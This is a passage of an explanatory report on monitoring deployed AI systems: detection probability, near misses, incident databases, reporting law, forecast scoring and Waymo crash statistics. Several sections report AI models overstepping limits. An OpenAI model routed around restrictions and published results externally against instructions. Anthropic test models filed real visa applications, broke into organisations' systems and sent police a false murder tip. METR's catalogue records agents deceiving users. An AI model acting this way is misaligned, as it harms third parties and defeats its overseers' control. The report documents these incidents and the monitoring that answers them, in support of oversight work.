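Suppose the pharmacy chain opens its chatbot to 1% of its customers, who have 30,000 conversations with it in the first month. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations will appear about 30 times, and the chain can fix it before giving other customers access. But a fault that occurs once in a million conversations has only a 3% chance of appearing. A small release limits the damage from common faults but gives almost no information about rare ones, so the chain has to keep looking for them as it widens access.

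The chain should pick its first users at random, because volunteers and employees tend to be patient and good at explaining what they want, which hides faults that other customers would run into. It also has to wait long enough for reports of problems to arrive. If news of a hospital case usually takes six weeks to reach head office, a month without one is no reason to widen access. The team should write down beforehand what it needs to see and for how long, because people under pressure to launch tend to accept whatever they have seen so far.

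### Flagged cases and random audits

Once the chatbot has a million conversations a month, nobody can read them all. Each night an automatic scan checks the finished conversations and flags those in which the chatbot may have left out an important warning, such as not to drink alcohol with a medicine. In one month the scan flags 2,000 conversations. Pharmacists read all 2,000 and find 400 real omissions.

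The chain can't calculate the chatbot's failure rate from these 400 confirmed omissions. Dividing them by the 2,000 flagged conversations gives 20%, which is the share of the scan's flags that are correct. Dividing them by a million conversations gives 1 in 2,500, which is the chatbot's failure rate only if the scan caught every omission. If the scan catches 80% of omissions, the true number is 500, and if it catches 10%, the true number is 4,000. The chain can't tell which is true from the flagged conversations alone. Comparing months doesn't help either, because confirmed omissions could rise to 600 just because engineers made the scan more sensitive.

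To estimate how often omissions occur, the pharmacists also read 5,000 conversations chosen at random from the 998,000 that the scan did not flag. They find six omissions, or 0.12%, which implies about 1,200 among all the unflagged conversations. Adding the 400 from the flagged conversations gives about 1,600 omissions in the month, of which the scan caught about a quarter. Because the estimate rests on only six omissions, the total could plausibly be anywhere from 840 to 3,000, but even 840 is more than twice the number the scan caught.

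Random audits can easily miss rare faults. If the pharmacists had found no omissions in the 5,000 conversations, the 95% upper bound on the omission rate, by the rule of three, would still have been 600 per million. They can do better by reading more of the conversations in which a mistake would matter most. For example, they could read one in ten of the conversations that mention a child and one in a thousand of the rest. To estimate the total, they would count each omission in the first group as ten and each one in the second as a thousand.

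AI companies automate much of this work. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes fast filters that screen messages as they arrive, slower classifiers that re-examine whatever the filters flagged, and periodic reviews of the logs. The slower classifiers can remove false alarms, but they can't recover a case that the fast filters missed. More sensitive filters create extra alerts, which employees have to check.

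### Reports, near misses and reviews

Logs don't show what customers do after a conversation ends, but customers and staff can report some of it. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. That figure excludes incidents that neither people nor monitors noticed.

A parent can tell the pharmacy chain that a child became ill, which no log would show. But customers can't report a wrong dose that looks right to them, and they rarely complain about flattery. The chain's pharmacists would recognise the wrong dose, but they don't see every question.

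Near misses are useful evidence because they are more common than actual harm. If one in a thousand of a chatbot's wrong doses puts somebody in hospital, pharmacists who correct wrong doses at the counter could log hundreds before the first hospital case. The count also depends on how diligently pharmacists log them, and they will log fewer if managers use the log to assign blame. A rising count can therefore mean better reporting rather than a worse chatbot. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

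The team has to define incidents and near misses before it compares counts. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during AI training and testing (NSA, *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance*). The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's restrictions or human oversight (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A control incident doesn't need to affect anyone outside the company. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

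Hoefer applies the definition to a test in which one of Anthropic's models had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications over several months. The government processed none of them. Hoefer thinks this looks like a control incident, but a team that requires actual harm would record it as a near miss at most.

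When something goes wrong, the team first secures the logs, then reconstructs what happened and looks for causes. Suppose the chatbot gave a parent an adult dose for a small child. The team finds that the parent had mentioned the child's age early in the conversation, and that an update two weeks earlier had shortened the part of each conversation the chatbot could use. The team then searches all conversations since the update and finds thirty more errors of this kind. It can trace errors this way only if it has kept records of its own changes to the chatbot as well as the chatbot's answers.

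The team then writes a set of tests based on the error, varying the medicine, age and wording. It withholds half of them from the engineers who repair the chatbot. If the repaired version passes the withheld tests too, the engineers have probably fixed more than the examples they were shown. The chain gives more customers access only after the chatbot passes, and then repeats the process.

### OpenAI's long-running model

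OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company went through this loop that year with a model it had trained to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. At first, OpenAI allowed only limited, monitored internal use.

During its limited internal release, the model then misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not captured. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction and returned to the user. The new model often kept trying and sometimes found a way around. In one case it published its results on a public website, following the rules of the benchmark it was working on, although OpenAI had told it to share them only internally. OpenAI quickly withdrew the publication, but people outside the company had already used the results.

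OpenAI explains that tests meant for shorter tasks can miss such behaviour. Many safeguards have a similar weakness because they judge one action at a time. Over a long session, a model can take steps that each look acceptable but together lead to an outcome nobody would have approved.

The company paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model further, partly to help it retain its instructions during long sessions. It also built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

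To check the new monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited internal access. Several weeks later, when it published its account on 20 July, it had observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards and was adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. Developers should therefore combine testing with limited, monitored use, and be able to pause or withdraw a model.

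The blogger thezvi praised OpenAI for pausing the model and for its candour, but he did not accept that the failure was unexpected. Writers on AI safety had long predicted that a capable system would work around its instructions to complete a task. He thought the new safeguards mainly catch such attempts and do little to remove the model's tendency to make them. He also objected that OpenAI had not explained why its earlier monitoring caught the behaviour only after it had happened.

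The old predictions are compatible with OpenAI's conclusion, because nobody could have listed every route the model would find. But they weaken the case for learning about this hazard from use. Outsiders had described it for years, so OpenAI could have built a specific test for it before anyone used the model, just as it could have built one for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. The predictions could not establish whether this particular model would misbehave every day or once a year, so OpenAI still had to find that out.

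All the evidence of improvement comes from OpenAI, which published no counts. If it replayed 20 cases and the monitor caught 18, for example, the monitor's true miss rate could plausibly be from 1% to 32%. OpenAI also notes that a replayed model does not always misbehave again, so some replays may not have tested the monitor. And the company could replay only failures it had already noticed.

### Why silence is weak evidence

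OpenAI's statement that it had observed no serious circumvention is reassuring only if it would probably have noticed one. It had been unaware for days of its own agents' attack on Hugging Face. The *detection probability* is the chance that the team notices an incident if one occurs.

If a team expects *λ* incidents in a year and has a probability *d* of noticing each one, the chance that it notices none is about e^(−*dλ*). Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot puts an average of five customers in hospital each year. If the chain has a 90% chance of hearing about each case, the probability that it hears of none in a year is only 1%, but if it has a 10% chance, that probability is 61%.

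Incidents can go almost entirely undetected when nobody is looking for them. The breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 had begun in April, but the company started looking for them only after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that ran the tests had known that the models had internet access. Anthropic could reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

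The review missed a batch of transcripts. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic came across this batch in August, while collecting material for METR's investigation, and found a fourth breach in it, dating from January. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic's wider search covered 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for closer review. Further analysis found no other case as severe.

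A monitoring system can also produce no alerts because somebody has switched it off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled both the blocking of dangerous answers and the logging of flagged ones. From May 2025 to April 2026, it affected about 133 million exchanges with people recruited by outside vendors to give feedback on the models. Reviewers could not have received an alert from any of these exchanges, whatever it contained.

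Some harm occurs where the developer can't see it. In July, during a test, one of Anthropic's models submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The website marked the tip as spam, so the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Developers also can't monitor models that people download, such as GPT-2. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that these models, and the agents people build with them, urgently need independent incident reporting.

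Harm can also develop slowly. If the chatbot's wrong advice about a medicine damages customers' livers over several months, the chain will not see this damage in the first weeks after launch, even if every customer reports every symptom.

Safeguards also limit the evidence, because the chain never sees how the chatbot would have answered the questions that the filter blocked. Statisticians call this the *selective-labels problem*, in which a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. A bank, for example, can't observe whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid their loans. If the chain estimates the chatbot's error rate from the questions the filter let through, it is using the questions that the filter rated safest.

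A safeguard that works can also make the danger look imaginary, which is called the *preparedness paradox*. Before the year 2000, organisations spent years correcting software that stored years as two digits. Few serious failures followed, and many people concluded that experts had exaggerated the problem. As with the pharmacy's quiet year, they could not tell from the outcome alone whether this was true. Comparing these organisations with others that had repaired less would have given better evidence.

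### Estimating what nobody noticed

A team can measure part of its detection probability by planting test cases. Suppose the pharmacy chain adds 200 invented conversations containing wrong doses to its logs, and the nightly scan flags 150 of them. The scan then catches about 75% of such errors, with a plausible range of 68% to 81%. Invented errors are often easier to spot than real ones, so the rate for real errors may be lower. The chain can also test its complaints line by having an employee report an invented case and timing how long the report takes to reach the team.

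A team can use two independent detection channels to estimate how many real cases both have missed. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. Suppose the scan finds 60 wrong doses in three million conversations. Pharmacists in the shops, who hear from customers and don't see the scan's results, report 40, and 12 cases are on both lists.

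The scan found 60 wrong doses, including 12 of the 40 that the pharmacists reported, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all wrong doses, there were about 200 (60/0.3). The two channels together found 88 (60 + 40 − 12), so they missed about 112. The scan had caught 75% of the planted cases, so those were probably easier to catch than real ones.

The estimate can change the team's conclusion. The chain's original forecast holds only if the chatbot states a wrong dose at most once in 28,000 conversations, or about 107 times in three million. The 88 known cases are within that limit, but the estimated total of 200 is nearly twice the limit. With only twelve cases in common, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 120 to nearly 300. Even the low end of that range is above the limit, so the chatbot probably fails the requirement.

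This calculation depends on the channels being independent, but they often pick up the same obvious errors. Suppose there were really 520 wrong doses, 120 glaring and 400 subtle. The scan catches 40% of the glaring errors and 3% of the subtle ones, while the pharmacists catch 25% and 2.5%. The scan would again find 60 errors and the pharmacists 40, with about twelve in common, so the chain would again estimate 200. It can reduce this underestimate by estimating glaring and subtle errors separately, if the two lists share enough of each.

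The estimate can also be too high. This happens if the chain phones every customer whose conversation the scan flags, because those customers then have less reason to go to a pharmacist and the lists share too few cases. The calculation leaves out any harm that neither channel can detect, such as growing loneliness.

The chain can let the chatbot draft answers to blocked questions and show them only to pharmacists. Suppose it does this for a random 5,000 of the 50,000 questions blocked in a year, and the pharmacists judge ten drafts to be dangerous. The filter then prevents about 100 dangerous answers a year, plausibly between 50 and 180. This also addresses the preparedness paradox, because it estimates what would have happened without the filter. To find slow harms, the chain could contact a random sample of customers who used the chatbot, and similar customers who did not, after three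 months and again after a year.

### What public incident databases can add

A team can also learn from other organisations' failures, many of which are in public databases.

| Database | What it includes | Where the cases come from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | Published reports, mostly news, that people submit and editors check |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Incidents and hazards, with harm in the OECD's four classes | Continuous monitoring of news media |
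| AIAAIC Repository | Public events that cause harm or could cause it | News media and public submissions |
| METR's catalogue | Agents acting clearly against the user's intention | Documented cases that METR collects |

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyses the AI Incident Database, which held 962 incidents in March 2025, and warns that the collection is not representative. Journalists prefer surprising or controversial events, and only a small fraction of their reports reaches the database, almost all of it in English. A few people with links to the database have each submitted hundreds of reports. Seven entries concern police use of one system for locating gunfire, a number that may reflect those contributors' interests as much as the system's faults.

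The entries are also hard to compare. The Epic sepsis model, which hundreds of hospitals adopted, has one entry, as does a single romance scam in which a French decorator reportedly lost $850,000 to somebody posing as Brad Pitt. None of these collections records how many people used each system without trouble, so a team can't calculate an incident rate from them. Technical causes are often missing too. The database's editors have tried to collect official responses from developers, but Richards and colleagues found that 97% of the reports labelled as responses did not meet the editors' definition.

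Combining databases adds cases but doesn't remove the bias towards incidents that journalists cover. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) merged material from the OECD, AIAAIC and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology into a set of 9,705 news articles. The three sources define harm differently, but all rely on news media. A team that used the overlap between two of them to estimate the number of unreported incidents would get too low a figure, because both miss the incidents that journalists didn't cover.

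METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, 25 of which involve both exceeding the task and some form of deception. No agent in the list took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence. That is mildly reassuring, but an agent that had successfully erased the evidence would be unlikely to appear in the list.

A release team can best use the databases to find hazards to add to its own list, because an entry proves that a kind of failure can happen, whatever its true frequency.

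### What companies have to monitor and report

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring or medicine, to monitor them in use and report serious incidents. According to Sidhu and colleagues, providers have 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. The definition of a serious incident covers only harm that has occurred, not near misses. In July 2026 an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

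Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) considers the Hugging Face breach reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be.

California's law on advanced AI models, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of critical incident require actual harm. The fourth is when a model deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition and takes effect on 1 January 2027, as WXXI News reported in October 2026.

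These thresholds exclude many events that a team would want to learn from. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the think tank GovAI, reports that California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold. GovAI recommends that lawmakers extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also proposes piloting protections for companies that report early and candidly. Companies might need these protections because, as Hoefer explains, a frank account of what engineers knew and which safeguards failed is as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

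The White House's Super Intelligence Force said in October 2026 that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put an official in charge of designing the process.

Reporting deadlines in the EU and California run from the time a company learns of an incident, so they give it no reason to look harder for incidents. Anthropic's model sent a false murder tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July. The company discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to AFP's report in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Even if the law had required a report, a 15-day deadline would have started only on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent the tip.

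## Scoring forecasts and revising estimates

At the end of a forecast period, a team has a list of probabilities, a record of what happened, and some idea of what the record misses. It can use these to grade its forecasters and improve its estimates for the next period. The calculations are short, and teams go wrong mainly because they have too few cases or because the system has changed since they collected them.

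### Grading a probability

The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 10% scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. The team averages the scores of all its forecasts, and a lower average is better.

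The *logarithmic score*, where lower is again better, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The same 10% forecast scores −ln 0.9, or 0.11, if the event does not occur and −ln 0.1, or 2.30, if it does.

Under both rules, forecasters get the best score they can expect by stating what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but states *p*. The Brier score she should expect is

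*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

She can't change the last term, and the term before it is zero only if *p* equals *q*. Her expected logarithmic score is −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Its slope is (*p* − *q*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)), so as *p* increases, the score falls until *p* reaches *q* and then rises.

Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If a company scores people by the absolute difference between probability and outcome, where lower is better, someone who believes a hazard has a 10% chance of occurring can expect a score of 0.18 by reporting 10% and 0.10 by reporting 0%. Forecasters would learn to report zero for any hazard they thought less likely than not. Even a proper rule can't ensure honest forecasts if a forecaster's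 bonus depends on the launch date.

The two rules differ most in how they score confident mistakes. If an event occurs after one person gave it 1% and another gave it 0.01%, their Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.9998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. A forecaster who said 0% gets an infinite logarithmic score, so a team that uses this rule should not accept forecasts of 0%.

### A register of ten forecasts

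Suppose the voice company made yes-or-no forecasts for ten hazards in 2027, such as a fake celebrity advertisement or a caller getting past a bank's voice check. Two of the ten led to incidents.

| Forecast | Hazards | Led to an incident | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 30% | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 80% | 2 | 1 | 50% |

The squared differences add up to 1.48, so the Brier score is 0.148. One forecast, the 80% for a hazard that didn't occur, contributed 0.64 of the 1.48. A colleague who gave all ten hazards 20%, the share that did occur, would have scored 0.160. The team also does better on the logarithmic score, with 0.45 against the colleague's 0.50.

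In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty

To get the *calibration error*, the team squares the difference between the forecast and the observed share in each row of the table, then averages over the ten hazards, which gives 0.023. *Discrimination* is the same calculation using the difference between each row's observed share and the overall share of 20%, which gives 0.035. The team subtracts discrimination because a forecaster who separates dangerous hazards from harmless ones should score better. *Base-rate uncertainty* is the overall share times its complement, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.160, and is the same for everyone who forecasts these hazards. The total is 0.023 − 0.035 + 0.160 = 0.148.

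Ten forecasts are too few to establish that the team overestimates danger, even though every row of the table shows fewer incidents than forecast. With so few hazards, the number of incidents can rarely match the forecast probabilities exactly, so even a perfectly calibrated team would have an average calibration error of 0.046, which is higher than the voice company's 0.023. With a thousand forecasts in the same proportions, chance would contribute only about 0.0005, and an error of 0.023 would be strong evidence of miscalibration.

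Murphy's split also explains how a useful forecaster can get a poor score. The pharmacy's statistician, who gave all 100 hazards a probability of 10%, has a Brier score of 0.090. The senior pharmacist, who gave 50% to the ten that led to incidents and 30% to the rest, scored worse, at 0.106. His discrimination is 0.090, the highest possible, but his calibration error is 0.106. Correcting his probabilities to match the outcomes would bring his score on these hazards almost to zero.

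Managers should not compare Brier scores from registers with different base rates. If only one hazard in a hundred leads to an incident, someone who gives every hazard 1% scores 0.0099 without knowing anything about the individual hazards.

### When the feared event doesn't happen

Two of the voice company's engineers estimate the chance that a fake recording of a finance minister will set off a bank run next year. One says 1 in 1,000 and the other says 1 in 100,000. The year passes without a bank run. Their Brier scores are 0.000001 and 0.0000000001, and their logarithmic scores are 0.001 and 0.00001. This outcome favours the lower estimate by only about 1.001 to 1. The company would need around 3,000 independent forecasts of this kind, all without an event, before the evidence favoured the lower estimates by 20 to 1.

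The choice between the estimates still matters. If a bank run would cost $1 billion, the expected loss is $1 million a year on one estimate and $10,000 on the other, so a safeguard costing $200,000 a year is worth buying only on the higher estimate.

A bank run would favour an estimate of 1 in 1,000 over one of 1 in 100,000 by 100 to 1. The logarithmic scores would then be 6.9 and 11.5, but the Brier scores would hardly differ, at 0.998 and 0.99998. The logarithmic score is therefore better suited to rare, severe hazards, although a team will seldom have an event to score. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) concludes that researchers forecasting artificial general intelligence also lack resolved forecasts with which to check their calibration.

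### What a team can score instead

A team can forecast milder events that happen more often. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), from the driverless-taxi company Waymo, explains that minor collisions happen much more often than severe ones, so their rate becomes clear after fewer miles. Waymo thought 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the two mildest of its four severity classes.

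Such *precursors* predict severe harm only if the ratio of mild to severe events stays the same, and Waymo's later figures suggest that it can change considerably. In Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, about one injury crash in 18 is serious. The company's published percentages imply that its own cars had about 183 injury crashes by June 2026, of which about three were serious. The human ratio would have predicted about ten. It overestimates serious crashes in this case, but would underestimate them for a system that prevents many small accidents and causes a few large ones.

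Estimating harm from near misses requires a similar assumption about how often they turn into harm. If only one wrong dose in a thousand puts a customer in hospital, that is partly because pharmacists correct the others at the counter. If the chain replaces some counters with collection lockers, pharmacists will log fewer near misses while more customers come to harm.

The voice company can also split the bank run into steps. Someone has to get the minister's voice past the voice check, the recording has to spread before anyone removes it, and depositors have to believe it. If the probabilities are 10%, 5% and 2%, the chance of a bank run is 1 in 10,000. Testers can try to beat the voice check every month, so the company can score at least the first forecast. But each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have succeeded. A person skilled enough to beat the voice check probably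 also knows how to spread a recording, so a 5% estimate based on ordinary users would probably be too low.

Another substitute is to pool the experience of many companies. If 200 companies run similar tools for five years without a bank run, the upper bound by the rule of three is about 3 bank runs per 1,000 years of operation. This assumes that the tools are alike, have similar numbers of users, and fail independently. If 150 of the companies license the same voice model, one flaw could affect them all at once, so the 1,000 years provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent years would.

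### Revising an incident rate

A team that counts incidents can use Bayes' rule to combine its earlier estimate with the new count. Suppose the pharmacy chain expects about four incidents a year from its chatbot but is unsure of the rate, λ. It can describe this belief with a *gamma distribution*, setting the distribution's shape to 2 and its rate to 0.5 years. The mean is then 2/0.5 = 4 incidents a year, and 90% of the probability lies between 0.7 and 9.5. This gives the belief roughly the weight of two incidents observed in half a year.

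Under this belief, the probability of each possible λ is proportional to λe^(−0.5λ), which is a gamma distribution with a shape of 2 and a rate of 0.5. If incidents occur independently, the chance of a year with none is e^(−λ). By Bayes' rule, the updated probability is proportional to the product of the two, λe^(−1.5λ), which is a gamma distribution with the same shape and a rate of 1.5. In general, the team adds the number of incidents to the shape and the years of observation to the rate. After one year without an incident, the chain's estimate falls from 4 incidents a year to 2/1.5, or about 1.33.

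This holds only if the chain would have noticed every incident. If it notices a quarter of them, the chance of noticing none is e^(−0.25λ), so the year counts as only a quarter of a year and the estimate is 2/0.75, or 2.67. If the chain knows of three incidents in the year, full detection would lower its estimate to 5/1.5, or 3.33, while detection of a quarter would raise it to 5/0.75, or 6.67. Because the same records can lower or raise the estimate, the chain should try several plausible detection rates before it decides anything.

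The chain also needs to write down beforehand how firm its estimate is. Otherwise, someone who dislikes the result could decide afterwards that the estimate had been very firm. A gamma distribution with a shape of 20 and a rate of 5 years has the same mean of 4, but the quiet year would lower that mean only to 3.33.

Insurers use an equivalent calculation called *credibility weighting*, a weighted average of the policyholder's own record and the figure for comparable cases. In the chain's quiet year with full detection, its own record of zero gets a weight of two thirds and the earlier estimate of 4 gets one third, which again gives 1.33. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies the approach to driverless cars whose operating conditions change.

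### Discounting old evidence

Suppose the old version of the chatbot led to eight incidents in four years, and a new model has led to three in its first six months. If the chain counts the old record in full, its estimate is 11 incidents in 4.5 years, or 2.4 a year. If it ignores the old record, the estimate is 6 a year, based on only three incidents. A compromise is to multiply both the old incidents and the old years by a weight. With a weight of a quarter, the old record counts as two incidents in one year, and the estimate is 5 incidents in 1.5 years, or 3.3 a year.

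The chain can choose the weight based on how much the rate changed between earlier versions. If it typically changed by a factor of two, the old record should get about the weight of two or three incidents, however long it is. It may get more weight after a minor update. The weight should also differ between kinds of harm, since a new model changes the rates of some more than others. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4, for instance, calculator hacking roughly tripled while hateful content about doubled.

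When the mix of users changes, the chain can often recalculate the error rate instead of discounting its old record. Suppose the chatbot states one wrong dose per million conversations about adults and ten per million about children. If 5% of conversations are about children, the average is 1.45 per million. If a new campaign for parents raises that share to 20%, the average rises to 2.8, even though the rate for each group is unchanged. The chain can predict this increase from its old record only if it counted the two groups separately.

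Changing safeguards can make old evidence almost irrelevant. If the chain removes its filter, it should treat the chatbot as a new product, unless pharmacists have already checked a sample of draft answers to the blocked questions.

### When to reopen the assumptions

The updating formula gives a new estimate even when its assumptions no longer hold. Suppose the chatbot causes 20 incidents in its first year. Starting from the estimate of 4, the formula gives 22/1.5, or 14.7 a year. But under the original belief, which allowed for rates much higher than 4, the chance of 20 or more incidents was only about 1 in 430. The chain should look for an explanation before using the new estimate. If all 20 incidents followed one faulty update, they are close to a single event, and 14.7 is the wrong rate for the chatbot with or without the fault.

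A long period without a known incident can be equally suspicious. The same belief gave a 2% chance of going three years without one. The chatbot may be safer than the chain thought, or the reports may be going to an address that nobody checks.

Some discoveries require a new estimate even if the count is normal, because they show that the old estimate described a different situation. Once Anthropic learned that the models in its cybersecurity tests had internet access, slightly raising an earlier estimate of the breach risk would have made no sense, since any such estimate would have assumed sealed tests. A new estimate is also needed when an incident takes a form that no entry in the register covers.

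Teams recognise such moments more readily if they have described them in advance. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers that anyone can observe. For example, they would revise the assumptions behind slower forecasts of AI progress if AI systems could complete on their own software projects that last several weeks, or had substantially automated more than half of AI research. A release team could likewise plan to reopen a forecast if more than 5% of incidents come from users under 18, or if the safeguards the team assumed are off for more than a day.

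### Driverless cars, where somebody counts the miles

For most AI products, outsiders know neither the number of incidents nor the amount of use. Driverless cars offer a better test because American authorities record road crashes and estimate the miles people drive. In *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The death rate on American roads in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

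This was the best case. To measure a death rate of that size to within 20%, the researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough for a similar demonstration. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

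Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, close to the 275 million in RAND's calculation. That doesn't settle the question of deaths, because RAND's figure applies only if nobody dies. Waymo doesn't report a separate rate for fatal crashes and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman objected to Waymo's suggestion that it was already saving lives. Waymo was then giving just over 50,000 paid rides a week, and he estimated that it might need 20 years without a death to match the average American driver. It has since grown far faster than that calculation assumed. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* uses serious injuries instead, and puts Waymo's rate at about a tenth of the human rate. Both positions can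 be right, because the evidence on serious injuries became strong long before the evidence on deaths.

Waymo's own researchers produced most of the early evidence. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Kusano and colleagues (2024) found 80% fewer injury crashes per mile for Waymo's cars than for human drivers, over 7.1 million miles. A second paper by the group (2025), the newest peer-reviewed one Waymo lists for this method, extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's latest figures, for all 271.3 million miles, are 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious ones. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) described similar figures for 220 million miles as peer-reviewed, but reviewers had examined the method, not the newer data.

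The most useful independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same areas. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. It had no fatal crashes, but human drivers would have been involved in only about 1.1 over that distance, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

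### Disputes over the benchmark

The main difficulty is deciding which crashes to count. In the period the IIHS study covers, companies had to report any contact that caused damage, while people often don't report even crashes with injuries. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of every crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Their counts allow three comparisons with the human rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles.

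| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Against human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reported crash on a public road | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Those people would probably or possibly report | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Only those they would probably report | 25 | 0.5 | 88% lower |

The top row is not a fair comparison, because it compares Waymo crashes as minor as scratches with other drivers' police-reported crashes. But it shows how much the result depends on which crashes are coded as reportable. Teoh and colleagues think they counted too many Waymo crashes if anything, because police were involved in only 68% of those they had coded as clearly reportable. However, police were also involved in 16% of the much larger group coded as not reportable. Across all the companies in the study, these shares imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159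 the researchers counted. Raising Waymo's total in proportion would reduce its advantage only from 68% to 64%.

Waymo assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes, so it raises its estimate of human drivers' injury crash rate to account for them. Without this correction, Waymo's own rate would appear about 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower.

Location makes a larger difference. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 human injury crashes per million miles, whereas the IIHS figure, from Teoh and colleagues, is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes would explain nearly all of the gap in Phoenix, where the figures are 1.95 and 1.33, but in San Francisco Waymo's benchmark would still be about 3.6 times as high. The most likely reason is that the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars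 drive most, and dense districts have more crashes. Waymo's adjustment is sensible in principle, but it should be checked independently because the two benchmarks differ fivefold. Waymo's cars still had fewer injury crashes in San Francisco than either benchmark, 76% fewer on the IIHS figures and 90% fewer on Waymo's own.

Another objection is that 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles in the IIHS comparison were empty, so nobody inside them could be hurt. Teoh and colleagues agree that this lowers the injury rate. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag inflated fell by a similar 82%, and this count doesn't depend on whether its own car is occupied. Empty cars therefore probably explain only a small part of the reduction.

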